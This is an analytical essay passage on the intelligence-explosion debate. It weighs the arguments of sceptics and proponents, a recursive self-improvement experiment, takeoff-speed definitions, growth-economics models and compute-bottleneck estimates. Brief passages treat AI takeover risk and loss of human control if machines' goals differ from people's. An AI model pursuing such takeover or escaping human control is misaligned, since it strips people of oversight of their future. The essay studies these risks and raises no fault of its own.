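Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete is now an obvious candidate, because it has grown exponentially since 2023. It is an imperfect measure of intelligence, since the tasks are unusually well defined and a model that can do eight-hour tasks isn't clearly eight times as intelligent as one that can do one-hour tasks. But the claim that performance grows linearly on "almost any metric" no longer holds.

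### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

I think Thorstad's objections defeat Chalmers's one example, the gap between Alan Turing and an average person. Turing worked when the easy ideas in computing were still undiscovered, which is when we would expect the highest returns. Chalmers could avoid the charge of confusing intelligence with design ability by speaking only of design ability. But Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his designing them suggests that he was far ahead of the average person rather than slightly ahead.

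Thorstad argues that some of Bostrom's other reasons are plausible but prove little. The first simulated brain would probably be easy to improve, a machine could absorb the Library of Congress, and its owners could buy more hardware. Any of these might bring quick gains, but Bostrom gives no reason to expect the gains to continue until the machine is superintelligent. Thorstad points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. Other reasons restate the hypothesis, such as the suggestion that one clever piece of software might produce superintelligence in a single leap.

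Bostrom's remaining argument, his appeal to history, assumed steady doublings under constant effort. But the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold. Thorstad concludes from this that recalcitrance, the effort a given gain requires, has been rising, and that Bostrom's equation would then not produce even exponential growth.

The rising research effort that Bloom and colleagues found in hardware doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. They measure the effort behind each *percentage* gain, while Bostrom's equation uses the effort behind each *unit* of improvement. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold, but the number of transistors engineers added to the best chip each year rose about three millionfold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If we put this decline into Bostrom's equation and let effort grow in proportion to ability (I), ability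 grows at a rate proportional to I^1.8, rather than Bostrom's I². That is a little slower, but still hyperbolic.

Thorstad can still reach his conclusion by arguing that intelligence rises far more slowly than transistor counts. But then the argument from the history of research effort is no longer independent, and the whole reply depends on the claim about linear performance.

### Getting better at a task and getting better at improving

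Walsh thinks one of the best arguments against the singularity is that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Deep learning made computers much better at recognising speech, but the speech recognisers didn't improve deep learning. Researchers did that, with difficulty. Similarly, people can get better at a particular task fairly easily, but learning how to learn is much harder, and IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century.

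Walsh's description of AI was fair when he wrote it in 2017, but it no longer is. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIDE² that rewrites the code of an AI research agent, tests the new version on a set of AI research tasks, and keeps it if it beats the best version so far. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score on hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a commercial agent that engineers had developed over two years. The gains carried over to four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

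The loop was narrower than the title suggests. The system changed only the code around the language models, such as how the agent searches and what it remembers, not the models themselves. The commercial agent wrote all of these changes, so the improved agents weren't improving themselves. Srikanth and colleagues then tried one of the improved agents in that job. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it was better at finding them than the commercial agent, and more runs were too expensive.

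Walsh's argument depends on that last comparison. An agent that gets better at research tasks but no better at improving agents would bring a series of gains without acceleration. AIDE² shows that AI can improve AI research methods, which is the weak first claim of the singularity hypothesis, but it does not settle the second.

Two of Walsh's other arguments are dated. He argues that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. But today's proposal is to speed up and copy a system that can already do research. Walsh also asks why a runaway should begin at the human level, given how often science has found that people are nothing special. On the modern argument, it needn't begin there. It begins when AI can do AI research, and human ability is relevant only because people do that research now.

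### Is intelligence one quantity?

Unlike the sceptics discussed so far, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea that intelligence is something that can go up or down. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that it is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, which varies between minds. A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts. If intelligence has no single scale, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and there is no single quantity for an explosion to increase. Kelly also criticises "thinkism", the belief that more thought can solve problems that require experiments and time.

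François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He says a human brain is suited to a human body and culture, and gets most of its power from the books, tools and institutions around it, so a single better brain wouldn't change much. Civilisation as a whole improves itself, he says, but it uses exponentially growing resources to make roughly linear progress.

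*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the premise Chollet was attacking, that someone will build a "seed AI" with slightly greater general problem-solving ability than people, and that this machine will set off the explosion. Chollet's essay argues fairly effectively against that premise, but less effectively against a scenario in which a company runs millions of automated researchers with computers to experiment on, a shared library of results, and something like a culture of their own.

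An intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity either. Chalmers had already noted that his argument works for programming ability alone. Chollet himself later defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks, allowing for what it knew beforehand. The loop only requires that one system can be more intelligent than another at the tasks that make up AI research, which Chollet's definition allows.

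The loop's results are less certain. A machine might reach superhuman ability at AI research without getting any better at running a hospital. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) takes the opposite view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He agrees that GPT-6 is lopsided, since it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos, but he says it does practically everything much better than GPT-3 did. If AI research produced another improvement that large in a single year, he argues, abilities would rise almost everywhere at once, even if they stayed uneven.

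### Naam's estimate

The most specific recent estimate from a sceptic is by Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If strength here means the same as k in Yudkowsky's uranium pile, then k is between 0.1 and 0.2. Each gain that people make would lead to a further gain of 10 to 20 percent of its size, then 10 to 20 percent of that, and so on. The total comes to

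1 / (1 − k), or between 1.11 and 1.25 times the original gain.

That is a useful bonus and nothing like an explosion.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of the research process. Each increase in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. In September, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the one before. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, draws on his experience of building language models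 to argue that self-improvement is real, but he expects friction to prevent a fast takeoff.

Less than six weeks after Naam claimed that there was no acceleration, METR reported on 5 November that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. Naam's point about short stretches of research is sound, but it describes a loop in which people still do much of the work. The loop gets stronger as people do less of the work, so its strength today is a poor guide to its strength under full automation. Naam himself says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

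Evidence of diminishing returns also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose three successive models score 90, 95 and 97.5 percent on a test, and each costs ten times as much as the one before. Plotting the score against cost gives a curve that rises steeply and then almost flattens, as if the technology were running out of room to improve. Plotting the error rate against cost, both on logarithmic scales, gives a straight line that suggests steady improvement, because each tenfold increase in cost halves the errors. Neither chart shows whether a model with half the errors can do enough extra research to pay for its successor.

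### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

Patel observes, in an essay that Smith quotes, that AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Patel thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research, because that work also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

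This weakens Thorstad's claim that running out of easy ideas is a feature of problems and not of researchers. A new kind of researcher found a great deal that generations of very good mathematicians had missed, so how hard an idea is to find depends partly on who is looking. The new researcher will presumably run out of easy ideas too, but it starts with a fresh supply. The results also make a ceiling just above human ability less plausible, and they should make everyone slower to call a forecast about AI extraordinary.

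The results don't remove bottlenecks in the physical world. A computer can check a proof quickly, without a laboratory, but testing a new training method means training a model with it, which takes chips and time. The results also don't bear on Walsh's main argument, since solving the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't make a model any better at solving problems. And they don't show what r is, because an explosion and a one-off gain would both begin with a burst of discoveries.

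The comparison between AI research and mathematics depends largely on whether AI research results are as easy to check. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work in building AGI lies in finding measures that a model can't game. Patel replies that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it could work out general relativity using nothing written after 1700. He adds that real advances show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating images.

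Patel also paid for a study of what has improved the first stage of training since 2019. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, work that AI could plausibly take over. Wu's objection still has some force, because the tasks that are easiest to measure, such as predicting text, are fairly different from what anyone wants a superintelligence to do.

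### The version that survives

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Nearly all of the objections above are about speed and scale. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do enough to matter for safety.

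*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, likewise distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. Such a middle case is mathematically possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite at any finite date, and Eth and Davidson's example of a thirtyfold gain in one year has an r below 1.

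Thorstad's definition excludes cases like these because it requires growth to be *sustained*. A reader of the online digest asked why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough. The answer in the thread was that growth which soon stops resembles world population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break would come when people were no longer the most intelligent beings in the world or in control of their own future, however long growth continued afterwards. This better explains why people worry about an explosion. If machines reached ten times human ability and stopped there, Thorstad would be right about the hypothesis, but people would still have lost control if the machines' goals differed from theirs.

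The weaker version supports less of the old argument for catastrophe. Thorstad points out that if superintelligence comes more slowly, competitors have time to catch up and governments have time to react, so it is harder to see how one machine could take over the world. He adds that anyone who expects less powerful machines has to explain in detail how they could do irreparable harm. He also argues that slower growth pushes the danger further into the future, when later generations will be better placed to deal with it. This last argument was more persuasive in 2024, before AI was doing a large part of the research at the companies that build it.

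## Very fast change without an explosion

Some people take a position between Thorstad's and Bostrom's. They expect AI to speed up the economy or science enormously, without any one self-improving system leaving everyone else behind. They disagree about what determines the pace.

### Hanson and the 2008 debate

Robin Hanson defended one such position against Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. The two debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI could improve itself from modest to world-dominating ability within weeks or even hours.

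Hanson agreed that tools help people make better tools. In his e-book with Yudkowsky, which collects their debate, he imagines a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to develop them in-house until it can take over much of the economy. Hanson thought investors should be very sceptical, because such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy. He also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make his own team better at building tools. The team invented the mouse and much else, but the rest of the industry adopted its ideas and the team never pulled ahead.

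Hanson's explanation is that each innovation depends on many others, most of which come from elsewhere. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with the path from gears to steam engines to railways, where various people made improvements over decades or centuries. A project that keeps its discoveries secret can't easily trade them for other people's, so projects usually do better by buying, selling and copying innovations.

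The change could still be very fast. Hanson has suggested elsewhere that an economy run by copies of human minds might double about every month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the growth would be concentrated in one place. An economist writing for Econlib sided with Hanson on that question, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

Events since 2008 have partly supported both sides. Several companies now sell general-purpose models of similar ability, which fits Hanson's view, and most of the information in them comes from text that millions of people wrote. But Hanson expected AI to need a great deal of slowly accumulated, specialised knowledge, whereas a few general methods turned out to work for a very wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky later said that this had happened much faster and earlier than in the scenario he had argued for in the debate.

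A close race may not stay close if progress speeds up. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, the leader's software is twice as efficient. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the fast end of Eth and Davidson's guess, a six-month lead makes it 64 times as efficient. Hanson's conclusion would then hold only if rivals could copy or buy new ideas within weeks.

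### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who pioneered training AI from human feedback, gave the gradual view a testable definition. In a 2018 essay, he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

"Slow" is a misleading name, because output that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes about 23 years to double. Even in its fastest sustained period, from 1950 to 1973, it grew by only about 5 percent a year.

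The research group AI Impacts checked whether anything faster than a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. It looked at estimates of world output over thousands of years to see whether each doubling had followed an earlier one that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC, when the figures are little better than guesses. So growth in a slow takeoff would be far faster than any on record, but growth has sped up in similar stages before.

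*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares a fast but continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every point but still too steep to ski safely. The article describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

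Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. So before anyone builds AI that can double world output in one year, someone will have built AI that can double it in four years. The same applies to self-improvement, since a weaker AI would also improve itself, only more slowly. Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

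Christiano thinks the best counterargument to his view is the gap between chimpanzees and people, which Yudkowsky also relies on. By analogy, a slightly worse AGI might be as useless for research as a chimpanzee. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every model as useful as they can. The record since 2018 supports him, because companies have sold successive generations of imperfect language models.

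He also thinks the two sides disagree more about what the world will be like when superintelligence arrives than about what superintelligence will do. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has already transformed the world by then, so a slower takeoff means more disruption sooner. He never meant the idea as reassurance. People could lose control of AI well before world output doubles, and in November 2026 he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

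World output may also be a poor guide to AI progress. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while it is a small part of the economy, then suddenly dominate the total. If everything else grows by 3 percent a year, an AI sector that starts small and triples every year passes Christiano's four-year test but fails his eight-year test. A sector that grows tenfold every year fails both. The AI sector's growth rate stays constant in each case. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* similarly argues that small economic effects are evidence against a slow takeoff with large economic consequences, but not against slow progress in AI itself.

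### A century in a decade

Output per person grew by about 2 percent a year in the twentieth century. At 20 percent a year, roughly the pace of Christiano's four-year doubling, ten years of growth would equal about 90 years at the twentieth-century rate. That conversion comes from *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk. In it, Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of such explosive growth once AI does most human tasks at 65 percent, and Matt Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

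MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar figure by estimating how fast research could go. They think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless there is an agreement to slow down. They argue that this pace doesn't require a software feedback loop.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to contribute as much. At the trends of early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability fell about tenfold each year, while the computing power companies had for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Together these trends make AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. AI's faster growth has little effect on total research effort while AI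 contributes little, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows at close to AI's rate.

To convert effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics, in which A is the level of technology and S is total research effort:

growth rate of A = αS^0.75 / A^2.4.

The exponent on S allows for duplicated work, so that a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent on A allows for ideas getting harder to find. When effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology settles at growth of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. A century in a decade therefore means 12.5 percent a year for ten years. Reaching that rate at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort, and staying there takes a further 40 percent more effort every year:

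21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620.

Research effort therefore has to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or somewhat more if it builds up gradually. The table compares this requirement with their two scenarios for the ten years after AI matches human researchers.

| Yearly growth | Cautious scenario | Aggressive scenario, with a feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
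| Computing power for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| Total increase in effort over ten years | about 10 million times | about 100 trillion times |

They calculate that even in the cautious scenario, the decade brings more than 300 years of progress. Returns diminish severely in this scenario, and ten million times the effort produces only about thirty times the usual progress.

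Progress at that pace would be hard to manage even if it never accelerated further, because people and institutions don't think faster when technology advances faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century compressed into ten years. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time, which more thinking doesn't supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust for this by treating thought and physical resources as partial substitutes, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, based on the share of research spending that goes on labour. Under this formula, fixed laboratories slow progress only modestly, and the two raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold to be safe. The result depends heavily on the formula, because if 30 percent of the work didn't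 speed up at all, as in the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes, no number of AI researchers could produce more than 33 years of progress in a decade.

One of their footnotes works through an intermediate scenario, in which AI first does the work that can run in parallel and extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments. Progress then depends on the logarithm of effort. A ten-millionfold increase in effort raises the growth rate from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year, and they concede that their case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. Their argument is weaker than that figure suggests, because effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold each year, the average rate is about seven times normal, which gives about 70 years of progress in ten.

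They have three replies. First, overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance very quickly while drug trials take as long as ever. Second, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of research on designing the best possible experiments. Third, developers could train AI specifically for research, which evolution never did with human brains. The second and third replies are reasons to expect more from each laboratory, but they don't establish how much more. The first is sound and fits the mathematical results of 2026, but most people would take a century of technological progress to mean more than a century of progress in mathematics and a decade in medicine.

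The cautious scenario also assumes that algorithms keep getting 2.5 times better every year for a decade while computing power for training doesn't grow at all, which isn't especially cautious. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the two rise together. Without better algorithms, effort would grow only a thousandfold, which is above their basic threshold but below the 10,000-fold they allow for laboratories. It is hard to see what except AI's own research would keep algorithms improving at that rate. So the calculation may need a feedback loop after all, though not an accelerating one.

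### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton co-author, Sayash Kapoor, expect the economic transformation to take decades. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term includes technologies with large effects. They reject fast takeoffs and think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent.

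*AI as Normal Technology* mainly argues that better AI changes the economy only after several further steps, each with its own speed limit. The table follows slides of the same title that Narayanan made for the World Bank.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability and the last few difficult cases |
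| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
| Adaptation | Extremely personalised software | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and social norms |

A model that passes the bar exam is an advance in the first row, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's daily work. Adaptation is the slowest stage because institutions set its pace. Factories, for example, had to reorganise to use electric power. Narayanan argues that slow adoption also holds back invention, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason.

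His adoption figures show how large the gap can be. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures predate the advances of 2026, so they are better evidence that such a gap can exist than of its present size.

The mathematical results of 2026 belong almost entirely in the first row, so they don't refute the argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) praised the essay but asked what would follow if it were wrong. He found that AI's economic effects so far were consistent with those of a normal technology. He was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought AI's unexpected new abilities could justify "extraordinary" government measures, including limits on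 what companies may release.

Slow adoption does little to answer this worry. It protects jobs because an employer has to decide to use AI and then reorganise the work, but an attacker who wants to shut down a hospital's computers needs only one capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that governments could make society more resilient without extraordinary intervention, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Narayanan adds in his slides that trying to keep AI in few hands makes any eventual shock more sudden.

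Their argument is also weakest for AI research itself, because an AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for customers, regulators or other industries to adapt. Narayanan made an explicit exception for something like this in his July 2026 ICML talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it", because he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In September he went further and suggested that a fully closed loop of AI building AI is a better target for regulation than computing power thresholds. The 2025 essay had argued that keeping control of AI required no drastic policies.

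Other critics reject the label "normal technology". *AI is not normal technology* (May 2026) finds significant flaws in the essay and suggests that it stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for educators, comes from the opposite direction and objects to the rhetoric of calling AI normal.

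Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the dispute has an easy middle ground. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they describe their view and its main rival as worldviews that each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. They found it strange that some readers had moved towards their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5, since one product is weak evidence about the long-run path of AI. One impressive proof is likewise a weak reason to abandon Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

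### What each view predicts

The table below compares what each view implies people should see in the next few years. Some entries are inferences from the arguments, and the last row gives the software explosion for comparison.

| View | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Several companies stay close together, and growth rises across many industries | One company pulls further ahead each year, and rivals can't copy or buy what they lack |
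| Christiano | AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year, and world growth passes 9 and then 19 percent, before output ever doubles in a year | Output doubles within a year after decades of ordinary growth |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Once AI matches human researchers, discoveries multiply, first in mathematics and computing and later in laboratory sciences | AI does nearly all the thinking in research for years, but new technology arrives little faster |
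| Narayanan and Kapoor | Benchmark scores rise quickly, while working hours spent with AI and productivity rise slowly | Large industries reorganise around AI within a year or two |
| Software explosion | AI software doubles in quality at ever shorter intervals on a fixed stock of chips | The doublings take longer and longer after AI takes over the research |

Ordinary economic growth in 2027 would be compatible with every row of the table. MacAskill and Moorhouse put revenue growth at the major AI companies at two- to threefold a year, and a sector growing that fast remains a small part of world output until a few years before it dominates. The share of working hours spent with AI and the gap between leading companies should change sooner. Signs of a software explosion would appear first inside the AI companies, and outsiders would see them only if the companies published the data or let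 someone in to measure.

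## Whether computing power limits self-improvement

AI research needs both labour and experiments. Someone has to think of a new training method and write the code, and chips have to run it, because theory rarely shows in advance whether a method will work. AI that does research can multiply the labour very quickly, but compute grows only as fast as factories make chips and companies install them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. Informed people who disagree about an intelligence explosion most often disagree about how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

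Automated researchers run on the same kind of chips as experiments, so using more chips for one also leaves fewer for the other. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Two models of research

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose chips become 10 percent cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by using about 10 percent more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 1. If they shift much further towards chips, it is above 1, and economists call the two inputs substitutes. If they hardly change the mix, because each researcher needs a certain amount of compute and has little use for more, the elasticity is close to 0, and the inputs are complements.

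Let L be labour and K compute, both equal to 1 at the start. With equal weights, the Cobb–Douglas model, which economists use when the elasticity is 1, is

output = K^0.5 × L^0.5.

For any other constant elasticity σ, the formula is

output = (0.5 K^ρ + 0.5 L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows what happens to research output if compute stays fixed and only labour grows.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | σ = 2 |
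|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.82 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.00 | 10.9 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.00 | 14.1 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

If the elasticity, σ, is below 1, output approaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers a company adds or how fast they think. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which rises steeply with σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 5. An elasticity of 0.8 gives 16, and 0.9 gives 512.

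A Cobb–Douglas model puts no ceiling on progress, but it weakens the feedback loop. Progress accelerates only if r, the returns to software research, multiplied by labour's weight, exceeds 1. If labour and compute have equal weights, the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* sets the weights by share of spending. Compute accounts for about two-thirds, so labour's weight is one-third and the threshold is 3, higher than any of the paper's central estimates of r.

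With an elasticity below 1, an explosion can last only if an unchanging team of people would already make faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) find fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In practice, companies would keep buying chips and the ceiling would rise, but the pace of progress would then depend on chip production again.

### Estimates from company data

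Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become far cheaper relative to salaries since 2014, so they looked at how much the companies changed their mix of the two in response. From 27 company-years of data ending in 2024, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. If that estimate is right, compute and labour are good substitutes, and automated researchers could make rapid progress without more chips.

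They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. If a new method has to be tested at nearly the size of the latest models, each experiment costs more as the models grow. A company whose compute and models both grow tenfold can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than salaries, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

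So the same data are compatible with self-improvement exploding or stopping completely, depending on whether experiments have to get larger as the models do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review from September 2026, considers the same question and finds too little data to settle it.

The estimates are also uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. In their second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took nine-tenths of the compute for research and development and final training runs one-tenth. The two estimates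 may be based on different definitions of experiments. If the true ratio was different but constant, the results would still hold, but if it changed over the decade, both could be invalid.

Whitfill and Wu report that their results stay qualitatively similar when they vary the data. But pricing compute differently lowers the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, an important change because it moves the estimate below 1. The margin of error includes 1, and with equal weights the ceiling would be about 325, so the new estimate suggests neither a tight limit nor good substitution.

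Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Like Ho and Whitfill, they would prefer randomised experiments, and they want companies to vary labour as well as compute. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

Such a survey could rule out the extreme case, in which doubling the number of researchers achieves nothing extra, but it could do little more. In the models above, doubling labour raises output by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, by 39 percent at 0.8 and by 41 percent at 1. No manager can judge a team's progress that finely, yet the ceiling is 2 in the first case and 16 in the second, and the third has no ceiling. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* replaces the constant-elasticity formula with a different model, but nobody can yet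 measure that model's most important unknown either.

### Training time, scale and stubborn tasks

Even if it could run plenty of experiments, a large automated workforce would have to wait for training runs to finish. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however fast the researchers think. With four generations of models a year, making ten years of progress in one year would require each model to be two and a half years of progress ahead of the last.

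Developers can use more efficient training methods to finish sooner or to build a better model, but they have to trade one against the other. If training becomes eight times as efficient, a developer can produce an equally good model in 11 days instead of 90, or train for the full 90 days and get a much better one. Or it could give the new model twice the effective compute and finish in about 23 days. Developers can also keep improving one model after its main training, without starting again. Eth and Davidson think that workarounds like these could let progress keep accelerating. The September review lists the same workarounds but finds no direct evidence of how much they can help.

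Some methods outperform older ones only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls an improvement scale-dependent if its advantage over older methods grows with compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that training algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for frontier models.

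This is a problem for the hope of automating research on a fixed stock of chips, because small tests would undervalue the best ideas. Some of what people have counted as software progress also came from moving to larger computers, and would stop if the computers stopped growing. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly finds that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

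Forethought points out that scale-dependence can also support an argument for an explosion. A company that automates its research will own far larger clusters than anyone had for most of the field's history, and many methods that work only at that size may still be undiscovered.

Some research tasks may also resist automation. Tadepalli models research as many tasks that partly depend on one another, with an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. (This is a different quantity from the elasticity between labour and compute.) If AI can do a share α of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, research output can reach at most

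(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − 0.61))

times what the human staff could produce alone. When AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about 6. At nine-tenths it is about 370. Thorstad's bottleneck formula gives only 10 in that case, because it treats every task as strictly necessary. If experiments don't run short, the last few tasks may therefore matter less than the rate at which AI takes over the others.

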